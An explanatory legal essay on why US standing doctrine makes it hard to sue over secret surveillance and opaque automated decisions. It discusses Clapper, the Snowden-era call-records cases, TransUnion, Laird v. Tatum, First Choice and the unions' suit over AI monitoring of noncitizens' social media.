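# Legal standing to challenge hidden AI surveillance and automated decisions

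## What standing requires and why secrecy makes it hard to show

In United States law, standing is the requirement that a person who sues have a personal stake in the dispute. A federal court that finds no standing dismisses the case without deciding whether the defendant broke the law. The requirement applies to suits against both companies and the government. State courts set their own rules on who may sue, and some are less strict.

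Standing is especially hard to establish for people who suspect that an opaque system has watched, scored or rejected them. A system is opaque to a person if she cannot tell whether it exists, whether its operator used it on her, or whether it affected a decision about her. She has to show the court what the system did to her, but the operator has the records.

The word "standing" does not appear in the Constitution, as Schwartz notes in *Privacy Standing* (2024). Judges derive the requirement from Article III, which limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies". In 1793 the justices refused President Washington's request for a legal opinion, but a general test of who may sue came much later. Anderson's Brookings Institution report, *Revisiting Standing Doctrine*, finds little sign of one for most of American history. Early judges dismissed some suits by people with no interest at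 stake, but often didn't make clear whether the Constitution required them to. The first modern standing cases date from the 1920s, and the phrase "injury in fact" dates from 1970. The Court combined the requirements for standing into a single test in 1992.

### The three elements

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), environmental groups challenged a regulation that let federal agencies fund projects abroad without consulting about endangered species. Two members swore that they had visited project areas in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return to see crocodiles, elephants and leopards, but neither had a date in mind. Justice Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, held that such "some day" intentions were not enough for standing, and he set out three things every plaintiff must show.

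The first is an injury in fact, meaning a harm that is concrete (it really exists), particularized (it affects the plaintiff personally) and actual or imminent. Lost money and physical harm qualify easily. A harm can qualify even if a great many people share it, as long as each suffers it personally. The interest every citizen has in seeing the government obey the law does not qualify. A plaintiff who wants an injunction, an order that controls future conduct, must show that she is likely to be harmed in the future, and a past wrong does not prove that by itself.

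Traceability is the link between the injury and the defendant's conduct. It is harder to show when a third party's choice comes between the two, as when a company sells a score and a landlord decides what to do with it. In the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed an abortion drug challenged the agency's decision to relax its rules on prescribing it. They neither prescribed nor used the drug, but argued that they might have to treat patients with complications. The justices unanimously found this chain of events too speculative and too long. The Court observed that the doctors' theory would also let an emergency-room physician challenge a higher speed limit.

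The last element, redressability, is the likelihood that a favorable judgment would remedy the injury. It usually follows once the plaintiff has shown the cause, since an order to stop the conduct would stop the harm. But four of the justices in *Lujan* thought the groups also failed on this element, because the agencies funding the foreign projects were not parties to the suit and one of them supplied less than a tenth of its project's money. The Court relaxes the test for a person with a legal right to a procedure. Someone who lives next to a proposed dam, for example, may sue over a missing environmental study without proving that the study would have stopped the dam. She still needs a concrete interest of her own, which living next to the site gives her.

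In *Lujan*, the Supreme Court said that a plaintiff who is herself the object of the challenged government action ordinarily has little trouble showing standing, while one who objects to the treatment of somebody else faces a "substantially more difficult" task. A person under surveillance is the object of the government's action, but she cannot prove it because nobody has ordered her to do anything or told her that she is a target.

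### What a plaintiff must prove, and when

The burden of showing standing rises as a lawsuit proceeds. In the complaint, the document that sets out the plaintiff's claims, general factual allegations of injury may suffice. The judge assumes that they are true, though courts now insist that the facts alleged make the injury plausible. In the next stage, discovery, each side can compel the other to hand over evidence. The defendant can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. To survive it, the plaintiff must produce sworn statements or other evidence of specific facts. If the case reaches trial and the defendant disputes those facts, the plaintiff must prove them. The two travelers in *Lujan* failed at summary judgment, though their statements might have had a better chance as allegations in a complaint.

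Courts ordinarily judge standing by the facts on the day the plaintiff filed. In August 2026 this rule counted against states that had challenged a presidential order on mail voting. The order told the Department of Homeland Security to compile a "Citizenship List" of voters and the Postal Service to begin writing new rules for ballot envelopes. JURIST's *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (2026) reports that the justices measured the states' injury at the time of filing, before the Postal Service had proposed anything, and found it too speculative. In the ruling, *Trump v. California* (2026), the majority described the order as an internal directive that "neither requires nor forbids anything of anyone outside the Executive Branch." An instruction to an agency to scan or score people is much the same, at least until an official acts on the result.

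Standing is also separate from having a law to sue under. A private right of action is a legal provision that lets the affected person sue, instead of leaving enforcement to officials. Congress can create one, but the plaintiff must still show a concrete injury, as the Court emphasized in a 2021 case about false terrorist alerts in credit files. *Article III Standing*, a critical history by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objects that judges now dismiss privacy suits even against companies that have plainly broken the law.

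Associational standing lets a group sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone, the subject fits the group's purpose, and the case does not need individual members to take part. Organizational standing lets a group sue for harm to itself, but spending money to oppose a policy does not count as such harm. The Supreme Court held in the abortion-drug case that a group "cannot spend its way into standing", which matters for any civil-liberties organization that pays to investigate a secret program.

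### Three kinds of opacity

Secrecy can hide different facts, and each gap damages a different part of the plaintiff's case.

Sometimes the public doesn't know that a system exists, so no one has a reason to sue. This was true of the National Security Agency's Prism and Upstream programs until newspapers published leaked documents about them in June 2013.

In other cases the public knows about the system, but no individual can find out whether the operator used it on her. She therefore cannot show injury in fact, which requires that the harm be her own. Lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups lost a Supreme Court case in 2013 because they could cite the surveillance law but could not show any interception of their own messages.

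A person may know that an operator used an AI system on her but be unable to tell whether it changed the outcome. For example, a rejected job applicant may learn that software ranked her application. Her injury is clear enough, since she did not get the job. But she cannot trace it to the ranking if a recruiter also read her file, and she cannot show that a corrected ranking would have helped.

### The circle

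Put together, the rules on standing and the rules on evidence produce an argument with four premises:

1. A plaintiff must show that the system injured her.
2. The operator alone holds the facts that would show it.
3. Only discovery can compel the operator to disclose those facts.
4. Discovery requires standing.

If all four hold, she needs the hidden facts to show standing and needs standing to get the hidden facts. This is the circle.

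Some of the premises are better supported than others. The second has good support for private systems. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) write in *A relationship and not a thing* that developers largely have a monopoly on information about how their systems work, protected by trade-secret law. They add that companies have a reason to stay ignorant of the harm their products do, since the law can hold them liable for dangers they knew about. If they do stay ignorant, discovery would turn up very little, because nobody would have recorded the effects. The third premise has exceptions, since leaks, audits and public-records requests sometimes reveal facts, but a plaintiff cannot count on them. A lawsuit may also fail to reveal the facts if the government invokes the state-secrets privilege, its power to keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security.

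The fourth premise is too strong. A plaintiff does not have to prove standing before discovery begins. She only has to allege it plausibly, and a person with some outward sign of what happened to her may be able to do that. The circle is complete only for someone who has no such sign. Much of the law on opaque systems therefore depends on how much a person must already know when she files.

Each of the main proposed remedies targets a different premise. Statutory rights address the first. If a law makes the secret scan or the secret file itself a wrong against the person, she has less to prove about its consequences. Notice addresses the second, because an operator that must tell people what it did is no longer the only one with the facts. Early disclosure addresses the fourth. The judge orders a limited exchange of evidence about standing before ruling on whether the plaintiff has it.

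### The transit example

A hypothetical case illustrates whom these rules leave out. A city transit agency scans 1,000,000 riders. Its system secretly flags 5,000 of them as suspicious, and police stop 50 of those flagged. A rider picked at random has a 1 in 200 chance of being flagged and a 1 in 20,000 chance of being stopped. A flagged rider has a 1 in 100 chance of being stopped.

If the agency keeps the whole system secret, none of the million riders knows enough to sue over the scan. If it announces that it scans everybody, each rider can truthfully say that it scanned her, and her claim does not fail just because a million others can say the same. She still has to persuade a court that a scan with no visible consequence is a concrete injury.

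The agency has singled out the 5,000 flagged riders, so their claim is more personal than that of the other 995,000, but they have no more information than the others. Any rider who files a complaint, flagged or not, can allege only a 1 in 200 chance of having been flagged. A riders' association may not escape this problem. With 2,000 members, it would have about ten flagged people on average and would almost certainly have at least one. But at summary judgment *Lujan* requires specific facts about one or more members, and the association can't use an average to identify which members were flagged.

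The 50 riders who were stopped know about the stop, which is the sort of injury courts recognize, but they may not know why it happened. If the officer gives some other reason, a rider can't see any link between the stop and the system, and she may sue over the officer's conduct without ever learning that software chose her. If she does learn of the flag, she can seek money for the stop, as Robert Williams did in 2021 after Detroit police wrongly arrested him. His suit also demanded changes to the department's use of facial recognition. Metcalf and colleagues point out that he could demand those changes only because the system had injured him individually. To get an injunction, the rider must show that she is likely to be stopped again, which depends on whether the flag is still in her file, and that is also hidden from her.

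So perhaps 50 people out of a million have a realistic path into court, and fewer if the police do not explain themselves.

### Why courts keep the requirement

Scalia summarized the test for standing as the question "What's it to you?" Defenders of the requirement rely mostly on the separation of powers. In *Lujan* the Supreme Court reasoned that the Constitution gives the President the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and that judges would take over that duty and become permanent supervisors of the executive if any citizen could sue over any breach. Defenders also say that parties with something real to lose argue harder and give the judge facts rather than just opinions. On their view, the people most directly affected should decide whether to sue, and grievances that everyone shares belong in elections and legislatures.

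The main reply is that no one can then challenge some unlawful acts. Schwartz quotes the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who writes that in such cases "the Constitution goes unenforced." The Court accepts this consequence. In the abortion-drug case, it rejected what it called the "if not us, who?" argument, as earlier Courts had.

Strict standing rules can let a project go ahead without a ruling on whether it is legal. In the Supreme Court case *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), the Trust tried to halt construction of a White House ballroom and relied on one member, a historian of architecture who regularly goes to look at the building. On August 31, 2026, five justices let construction continue because the Trust probably lacked standing, without deciding whether the project was legal. Chief Justice Roberts and three colleagues dissented. They thought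 the project was likely unlawful and the historian's injury was as real as that of someone who wants to see a crocodile. Dorf on Law's *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (2026) agrees with the dissent.

Critics also doubt that judges apply the test evenly. Anderson cites a study of environmental cases that found appellate judges appointed by Republicans were five times more likely than those appointed by Democrats to dismiss for lack of standing. The Supreme Court does sometimes find standing, however. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), it let a congressman challenge the counting of late-arriving ballots without proof that they might make him lose the race, reasoning that a candidate's interest in a lawful count differs in kind from a voter's.

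Leaving shared grievances to elections is much easier to justify when voters know what the government is doing, as they did with the abortion drug and the ballroom, than when a program is secret. In 1974 the Court dismissed a taxpayer's suit over the government's failure to publish the Central Intelligence Agency's spending. It reasoned that the secrecy affected all members of the public alike, but that secrecy also left voters without the figures they needed to judge the spending at the polls.

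Unlike that taxpayer, a flagged rider in the transit example has the personal stake that the Court demands, because the agency picked her out. She loses because she cannot prove that stake, and none of the usual reasons for requiring standing gives a court a reason to turn her away.

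## Proving that one was or will be watched

The leading Supreme Court case on people who cannot prove that the government watched them is *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). It concerned Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. Under the older parts of the Act, officials had to show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that a target was a foreign power or its agent before they could intercept the target's communications. Section 702 removed that requirement for foreigners abroad. The court instead approved general procedures, and officials could then choose the targets themselves for up to a year, as long as they were seeking foreign intelligence. They could not target Americans, but if an American phoned or emailed a target, they could collect both sides of the conversation.

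The plaintiffs were American lawyers, journalists and organizations whose work involved such conversations. Scott McKay, a lawyer, represented Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, and Sami Al-Hussayen, who was acquitted of terrorism charges in 2004. McKay swore that the government had intercepted about 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving Al-Hussayen under the older law. Sylvia Royce, another lawyer, took calls from a Guantánamo prisoner's brother in Germany. Joanne Mariner, a human-rights researcher, looked for people whom the Central Intelligence Agency had sent to countries that tortured them.

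The plaintiffs sued on July 10, 2008, the day the surveillance provision they were challenging became law. Officials had not had time to use the new power on them, so they had to prove that they would be monitored later. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Amnesty v. Clapper*, a trial judge found only "an abstract fear" of monitoring in 2009, an appeals court reversed in 2011, and the Supreme Court reversed again by five votes to four.

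### A chain of five links

The appeals court had asked whether there was an objectively reasonable likelihood of interception. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, held that this was too lenient, because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" to count. He then split the plaintiffs' fear into five events, all of which had to happen:

1. The government decides to target the foreigners they talk to.
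2. It uses Section 702 and not some other power.
3. The special court approves.
4. The interception succeeds.
5. The plaintiffs are parties to the conversations it captures.

Justice Alito thought the plaintiffs were guessing at every step of their argument. McKay, a lawyer, had written that lawyers like him "now have to assume" that the government may monitor all their international communications. The Supreme Court ruled that this assumption was not enough, because plaintiffs need specific facts at summary judgment. It also refused to have the government tell the judge in private whether it was monitoring the plaintiffs.

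The second link is a problem for traceability as well as injury. Besides Section 702, the government can use the older parts of the Act, ask foreign intelligence services, or rely on programs that it says need no approval under the Act. So even a plaintiff who proved that officials would intercept her calls would still have to prove which legal power they would use. Oddly, the more ways the government has to listen, the harder it is to challenge any one of them. Justice Breyer, dissenting, partly answered this by pointing out that some of the plaintiffs' contacts, such as prisoners' relatives, were not agents of any foreign power, so Section 702 covered them but the older parts of the Act did not.

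The plaintiffs also pointed to the burden of precautions they were already taking. Some avoided sensitive subjects on the phone, and some said they would have to fly abroad to talk in person. The majority held that people "cannot manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending. Otherwise, it reasoned, anyone could get an easier standard of proof "for the price of a plane ticket." The plaintiffs had documented only one trip, a lawyer's visit to New York City, and McKay had had reason to take the same precautions before 2008. The majority treated these burdens as a product of the plaintiffs' fear of surveillance, citing *Laird v. Tatum*, a 1972 case about Army surveillance.

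Breyer replied that the Court had accepted costs of this kind only three years earlier. In *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), alfalfa farmers had standing because they would have to test their crops for genes from a neighbor's engineered alfalfa, even if the tests found none. Alito answered that those farmers had evidence that growers were already planting the engineered seed in all the major seed-producing areas, and that pollinating bees fly at least two to ten miles. That is a real difference between the cases, but the equivalent facts in *Clapper* were secret.

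The majority softened the test in a footnote, conceding that the Court does not always require literal certainty and has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" that leads people to take reasonable precautions. It thought the plaintiffs failed even on that standard. A year later the Court named the two standards as alternatives, as *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, a 2024 article in the Michigan Law Review, points out. A plaintiff today can therefore rely on either.

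### Breyer's dissent and the arithmetic

Breyer did not think the harm was speculative. The plaintiffs discussed the subjects that Section 702 was written to cover, and the government had a strong motive to listen, had listened before, and had the technology to do it again. To expect an interception, Breyer wrote, "we need only assume that the Government is doing its job." He thought that anyone who wants to defeat such a natural inference should have to explain why it fails, just as someone who expects dry streets in pouring rain should have to point to a special chemical on the road. He also asked whether a court would turn away homeowners because an unlawful dam created a 60 percent risk of flooding their houses instead of a 90 percent risk.

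Neither side estimated the probability of the chain of events. The figures below cover one plaintiff and one foreign contact over a year, and all are invented except the special court's approval rate. Breyer noted that in 2011 the court approved 1,674 of 1,676 applications and the government withdrew the other two.

| Link | Links unrelated | Each link given the ones before |
|---|---|---|
| Officials target the contact | 50% | 50% |
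| They use Section 702 | 80% | 95% |
| The special court approves | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The interception succeeds | 90% | 98% |
| The plaintiff is on a captured call or email | 50% | 90% |
| All five | 18% | 42% |

A chain looks weak because the probabilities of its links multiply. In the middle column, each link has at least a 50 percent chance, but the whole chain has only an 18 percent chance. Even if every link had a 90 percent chance, the chain would have a 59 percent chance, about the same as Breyer's lower flood risk.

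But the links affect one another. Officials who bother to target a man can probably collect his messages, and someone who calls him every week will probably turn up in them. The last column allows for this, and the total more than doubles. If the later links followed automatically from the first, the total would be 50 percent.

The number of contacts matters even more. Suppose a lawyer has 20 contacts, and for each one there is an independent 18 percent chance that officials intercept her talking to that person. The probability that they intercept her talking to at least one of them is 1 − 0.82²⁰, or about 98 percent. With ten contacts, it is about 86 percent.

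The chances for the 20 contacts are unlikely to be fully independent, however. The special court approves procedures for the whole program, and officials may make a single decision about which power to use for people of this sort. If there is a 20 percent chance that they use another power for all 20 contacts, the lawyer's total chance cannot rise above 80 percent, however many people she calls.

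For a plaintiff like McKay, Breyer's estimate of a very high likelihood of surveillance is more realistic than the majority's view that it was speculative. The majority could still reply that the inputs are guesses, since the most important one, the chance that officials target a particular contact, depends on a secret government list.

Courts have been wary of a different calculation, which adds up small risks across many people. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups with hundreds of thousands of members argued that some member was bound to visit a forest affected by a new rule. The Supreme Court rejected this argument without knowing who would go where. Some lower courts have been more willing to add up risks. *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* describes a Florida voting case in which about 200 members of a civil-rights group each had a 2 percent chance of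 having their registration rejected, which makes at least one rejection 98 percent likely. The appeals court found standing. But in a case about tire-safety rules, then-Judge Kavanaugh wrote that it does no good to "string together 130,000 remote and speculative claims."

That objection is weaker against the lawyer with 20 contacts, because her calculation adds up risks to one person. The court knows who will suffer the injury and is unsure only about which conversation will cause it.

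### What the Snowden documents changed

A little over three months after *Clapper*, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency. The first was an order from the special court requiring Verizon Business Network Services to hand over daily records of all its customers' calls. The records listed numbers, times and durations, but not what anyone said. The government based this program on a separate law, Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Three appeals courts then reached different results on standing.

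The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a customer of the company named in the order. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the ACLU had standing. (James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, was a defendant in both cases.) The group did not have to speculate about whether the government had its records, because the government's order proved it. The court also held that Section 215 did not authorize collection on such a scale.

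In *Obama v. Klayman* (2015), the plaintiffs challenged the same program, but they were customers of Verizon Wireless, which the leaked order did not mention. A trial judge had ordered the government to stop collecting their records. The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit set that order aside, and its three judges disagreed about why. Judge Brown thought it reasonable to infer that a program meant to trace terrorists' calls would include the largest carriers. She found this enough to let the suit continue, but not to justify an injunction before trial, which requires a stronger showing. Judge Williams also voted to send the case back, while Judge Sentelle would have dismissed it. The plaintiffs then added a customer of Verizon Business Network Services, and the trial judge granted a new injunction that covered only him and his law firm. The appeals court suspended it, and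 the program ended within weeks.

Elliott Schuchardt, a Pennsylvania lawyer, sued over Prism, the Section 702 program that collects messages from internet companies. Relying on the leaked documents, he alleged that the government was storing nearly all Americans' email, including his own. In *Schuchardt v. President* (2016), the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit let the case proceed. It reasoned that if Prism collected everyone's messages, it had collected his, and that a plausible allegation was enough at that stage. In 2020 the same court ruled against him at summary judgment because, as *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* reports, he had no evidence to support his allegations.

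The outcomes depended mainly on how closely the leaked documents matched each plaintiff and how much proof the stage of the case required. The ACLU had a document about its own phone company. The wireless customers had one about their carrier's sister company and asked for an injunction, so they needed strong proof early. Schuchardt had press reports about Prism in general, which were enough for a complaint but not for later stages. In a case about another program, the Wikimedia Foundation collected enough evidence to survive summary judgment on standing, but then lost because of the state-secrets privilege.

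Customers of the two Verizon companies were equally worried, and perhaps equally likely to be in the database, but the leak happened to include only one company's order.

### Replacing probability with exposure

*Standing and Probabilistic Injury* proposes that courts stop looking for a threshold. It separates two questions that courts often combine: whether the challenged policy was ever applied to the plaintiff, and whether a person it was applied to will suffer harm. *Clapper* falls under what the article calls "undisclosed exposure," where a plaintiff cannot know whether the policy was applied to her.

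Article III sets no figure for how probable an injury must be, and judges are poorly placed to estimate one. The paper therefore recommends asking who should decide whether a risk is serious enough. This is often the legislature, whose laws can define which harms count. The judge would apply the ordinary rules for complaints and leave doubts about timing to other doctrines, such as ripeness, the requirement that a dispute be ready for decision.

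This explains two of the three rulings well. Once the ACLU had proved exposure, the court needed no estimate of probability. In 2016 the judges asked only whether Schuchardt's account was plausible, as the article recommends. It explains *Klayman* less well, because Judge Brown's inference about large carriers was an estimate of probability, even though she gave no number, and her colleagues disagreed about how much it proved. A plausibility standard still requires such estimates, but it sets a lower threshold and applies it earlier, which helps people with partial evidence.

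The article also argues that *Clapper* should apply only to secret government surveillance. It argues that in other cases plaintiffs usually know whether a policy applied to them or can find out through early discovery, and it reports being "not aware of many" exceptions. This is too optimistic about opaque systems. A rejected tenant may not know that a company scored her, so she never gets as far as discovery.

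### When software scans everybody

Most of the links in the *Clapper* chain concern selection. The government had to target the plaintiff's contact, and the communications it collected had to include the plaintiff's. Software that can examine every message, call record or face makes this selection unnecessary. The operator scans everyone first and uses the results to decide whom to look at more closely.

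A plaintiff who uses the service easily meets the "certainly impending" test if she can prove that the system exists and scans every user, because her own data is then almost certain to be scanned. The operator's better defense is that a machine processed the plaintiff's data, no human read it, and nothing happened to her.

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, supported that defense in the Washington Post in 2005. He argued that a computer is not a sentient being, so its sifting cannot invade privacy, and that it protects privacy by keeping most messages away from human readers. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* also supports the defense. A credit agency had put false terrorist alerts in people's files, and the Court denied standing to 6,332 of them because nobody outside the company had seen their alerts. If a false accusation in an unread file is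 not a concrete injury, a scan that finds nothing looks even less like one. Opponents of standing can also argue that granting it would let every phone user in the country sue over a bulk program.

The Second Circuit took the opposite view in *ACLU v. Clapper*. The government had said that its analysts reviewed only a tiny share of the call records, but the court observed that the government's computers had to search all of them, including the ACLU's, to find a match. The court reasoned that a manual search would have injured the ACLU, and that using a machine might reduce the intrusion but did not remove the injury. In the earlier *Clapper* case, Breyer noted that nobody denied that intercepting a private conversation is a concrete injury.

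Older case law also supports this view. *TransUnion* compared the alerts to defamation, which requires an audience, but spying is closer to intrusion on a person's seclusion, which does not. In *Hamberger v. Eastman* (1964), a landlord had hidden a listening device in a couple's bedroom, and New Hampshire's highest court let them sue without claiming that anyone had listened.

The argument for injury is stronger when the operator keeps the data or acts on the result. Human review used to be a fair sign that harm might follow, because only a person could act on a letter or a recording. Software can now flag someone, lower her score or block her account before any person is involved. The defense that no person read the data is strongest when a scan deletes everything at once and triggers no action. Even if a court found standing in such a case, it would still have to decide whether the scan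 was a search and whether it was reasonable, and the operator might well win.

### Back to the transit system

Suppose the transit agency announces that it scans all 1,000,000 riders. If a machine scan is an injury, each of them can sue, and a daily commuter can seek an injunction because the agency will scan her again tomorrow.

If being scanned is not an injury, the 995,000 riders the system cleared have no case over the scan. They would have to rely on the risk of a police stop, which is 1 in 20,000. Even if a rider faced that risk every year for 40 years, the total would be only about 1 in 500, far from "certainly impending." The 5,000 flagged riders would have to argue that the secret flag is itself an injury.

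The 50 riders whom police stopped can seek money, but an injunction is harder to get. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police choked Adolph Lyons unconscious after a traffic stop. The Supreme Court let him seek money but not an order against future chokeholds, because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again. Courts still follow *Lyons*, but *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* would treat a live claim for money as enough for standing and let the judge consider the risk of repetition when choosing a remedy. A stopped rider would then have standing to seek an injunction without first proving that her flag is still active.

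If the agency announces nothing, a leak might help some riders and not others. A leaked contract for cameras at her own station would put a rider in the ACLU's position. If the contract named only the next station on the line, her position would be closer to that of the Verizon Wireless customers. Her inference would be reasonable, but a judge might not accept it.

### Section 702 after its repeal

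Section 702 is no longer in force, but surveillance under it continues. In April 2026, lawmakers who wanted the Federal Bureau of Investigation to get a warrant before searching the data for information about Americans opposed a renewal and forced a ten-day extension, as Guariglia (2026) describes in *Keep Pushing*. The House rejected a further extension on June 11. The law had never lapsed before, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

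The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the provision repealed itself on June 12, as scheduled, but that orders already in effect stay valid until they expire. The special court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the last day of that surveillance as March 17, 2027. Michigan Public (2026) reported that agencies use the program to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year.

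Congress had not renewed the law as of November 20, 2026. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, want to renew it before the new Congress takes office. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewing it without major reforms. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill.

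The deadline makes it harder to sue now to stop future interceptions. Unless Congress acts, all five events in Alito's chain would have to happen before March 17. After that date, the government would generally need a separate order, with probable cause, for each target. The Congressional Research Service notes that two senior Republican senators have urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. If the President signed one, a plaintiff who could prove that officials were intercepting her calls would again have to prove which legal authority they were using.

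## Whether fear of surveillance is an injury

People who cannot prove that officials watched them sometimes rely on a different injury, the chilling effect, which is the loss of lawful speech or association when people fear how the government may respond. A plaintiff who has stopped speaking does not need to predict a future interception, because the loss has already happened.

Plaintiffs base three different claims on fear of surveillance. The first relies on the plaintiff's own reaction. In the transit example, a rider might stop taking the train to political meetings because she thinks the system could flag her. The second relies on other people's reactions. A tenants' group might lose half its audience because other riders stay home. The third relies on a threat. The mayor might announce that police will use the system to find his critics, and a critic might then stop speaking out.

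### Laird v. Tatum

In January 1970, Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, revealed that the Army was keeping files on civilian political activity. The Army had expanded this work after the President sent troops to the Detroit riots of 1967. Agents clipped newspapers and attended public meetings, and the Army stored their reports in a computer data bank. Arlo Tatum and other activists sued, but the Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972).

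Chief Justice Burger wrote that a "subjective 'chill'" could not replace "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm." He accepted that the government can violate the First Amendment merely by deterring people from speech or association. But in the earlier cases officials had used a "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory" power over the plaintiff, while the Army had not ordered Tatum to do anything. In those earlier cases, for example, one state's bar had required applicants to disclose their political memberships, and the Post Office had made people request communist mail in writing.

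The plaintiffs also had trouble showing any chill. Their lawyer conceded that they were not easily frightened and said they were suing for millions of less courageous people. This difficulty is common, because a person willing to sue the Army in her own name is poor evidence that the Army silences people. Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought their standing was obvious because the Army had been watching them and their groups.

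The best defense of *Laird* is that fear is easy to claim and hard for a judge to check. If fear were enough for standing, anyone who disliked a program could challenge it by claiming to be nervous. In 2013 *Clapper* extended *Laird*'s rule to money that people spend on precautions. But a person who has stopped going to meetings out of fear has lost just as much whether or not a court can verify her reasons. *Laird* therefore makes more sense as a demand for outside evidence than as a finding that people frightened into silence are unharmed.

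### When other people react

Later courts accepted several kinds of outside evidence, most often the behavior of other people. In 1974 a youth group allied with the Socialist Workers Party challenged the Federal Bureau of Investigation's plan to send informants to its convention. The group alleged that delegates would stay away and that some could lose their jobs if the informants passed on their names. Justice Marshall, ruling alone on an emergency request, found these allegations specific enough for standing but refused to bar the informants.

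In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), a California state senator wanted to show three Canadian films that the Justice Department had classed as "political propaganda." He supplied a poll and expert statements suggesting that voters would hold it against him if he showed them. The Supreme Court found that he had standing because he risked harm to his reputation, which is more than private unease.

The case closest to that of the tenants' group is *Presbyterian Church v. United States* (1989), from the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Immigration agents had secretly recorded services at Arizona churches that sheltered Central American refugees. When the churches found out, attendance and donations fell, and one Bible study group closed. The court held that the churches themselves had suffered these losses, which differed from the subjective chill in *Laird*.

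Plaintiffs can also distinguish their case from *Laird* by alleging unequal treatment. In *Hassan v. City of New York* (2015), the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit let Muslims challenge a program under which police had allegedly watched them because of their religion. The court held that being singled out was an injury even if nobody changed their behavior.

The churches and the Muslim plaintiffs could sue only because a criminal prosecution in Arizona and press reports in New York had revealed the surveillance. If the agents had kept their recordings secret, church attendance would probably not have fallen.

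### A demand for donors' names

The Supreme Court took a broad view of chilling effects in 2026, in a case about an open demand for information. First Choice Women's Resource Centers is a religious charity in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. In 2022 the state attorney general set up a "strike force" on reproductive rights, which accused groups like First Choice of misleading the public. In 2023 he subpoenaed 28 categories of documents from the charity, although his office had received no public complaints about it. The subpoena demanded the name, phone number, address and employer of everyone who had donated by any means other than one particular web page.

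First Choice sued in federal court. Some of its donors said anonymously that they would have been less likely to give if they had known a hostile official might find out. Two lower courts found no injury, because no state court had yet ordered the charity to hand over the records.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed on April 29 in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026). Justice Gorsuch wrote for the Court that the attorney general's demand began injuring the charity's freedom of association when it was made and would continue to do so as long as it remained outstanding. Because this injury was enough for standing, the Court did not decide whether the charity also faced a credible threat of enforcement.

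The attorney general made three arguments. He argued that the subpoena created no duty until a state court enforced it, but the Court thought donors would reasonably hesitate to give in the meantime. He pointed to the exempt web page, but the Court replied that the government may not push a disfavored group into one approved way of raising money. Finally, he argued that a court order could keep the names confidential. The Court answered that official demands for private donor information deter people even if the information never becomes public. This point helps people under surveillance, because they also mainly fear the officials who hold the information.

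The decision fits within *Laird*, since a subpoena is a form of compulsion even when a court must enforce it. The court also considered how a reasonable donor would react, so the result does not depend on one person's fears. But the decision is much less useful against secret monitoring. First Choice had received a subpoena from an identifiable official, and a court could block it. If the attorney general had secretly obtained the same names from a payment company instead, he would have learned just as much, but the donors, unaware, would have kept giving, and the charity would have had nothing to challenge.

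### The unions' case against social media monitoring

*UAW v. Department of State*, filed in New York on October 16, 2025, falls between an open demand and secret monitoring. The United Automobile Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers brought the case, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, is among their lawyers. The unions allege that the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security use AI and other automated tools to search the social media posts of visa holders and permanent residents for views the government dislikes.

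The government has announced parts of this effort. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* lists a March 2025 directive to check the social media of all student-visa applicants and a $30 million award to Palantir to build a platform called ImmigrationOS. In September 2025 the State Department told consular officers to take "appropriate action" over noncitizens' comments on the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. But an individual union member cannot find out whether the software has examined her posts or how it classified them.

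The unions' legal claims, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes them, combine all three kinds of chilling effect. The unions say that the government monitors noncitizens for their opinions and threatens to punish them, that members have stopped speaking out, and that other members can no longer hear from them. They also object that people already in the country who reapply for visas must make their profiles public, and they allege that officials hold it against those who refuse.

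In the current complaint, EFF (2026) and the unions' other lawyers add that members have withdrawn from union activities because they fear the program will cause immigration trouble for them or their associates. The unions say that this has hurt recruitment, retention and organizing, and that they have had to redirect resources to make up for it.

The U.S. government (2026) argued that no individual member had standing, that the subject did not fit the unions' purposes, and that the unions had suffered no injury of their own. In May, two weeks after *First Choice*, it still maintained that the unions had neither associational nor organizational standing. It also argued that three provisions of immigration law barred the order the unions wanted.

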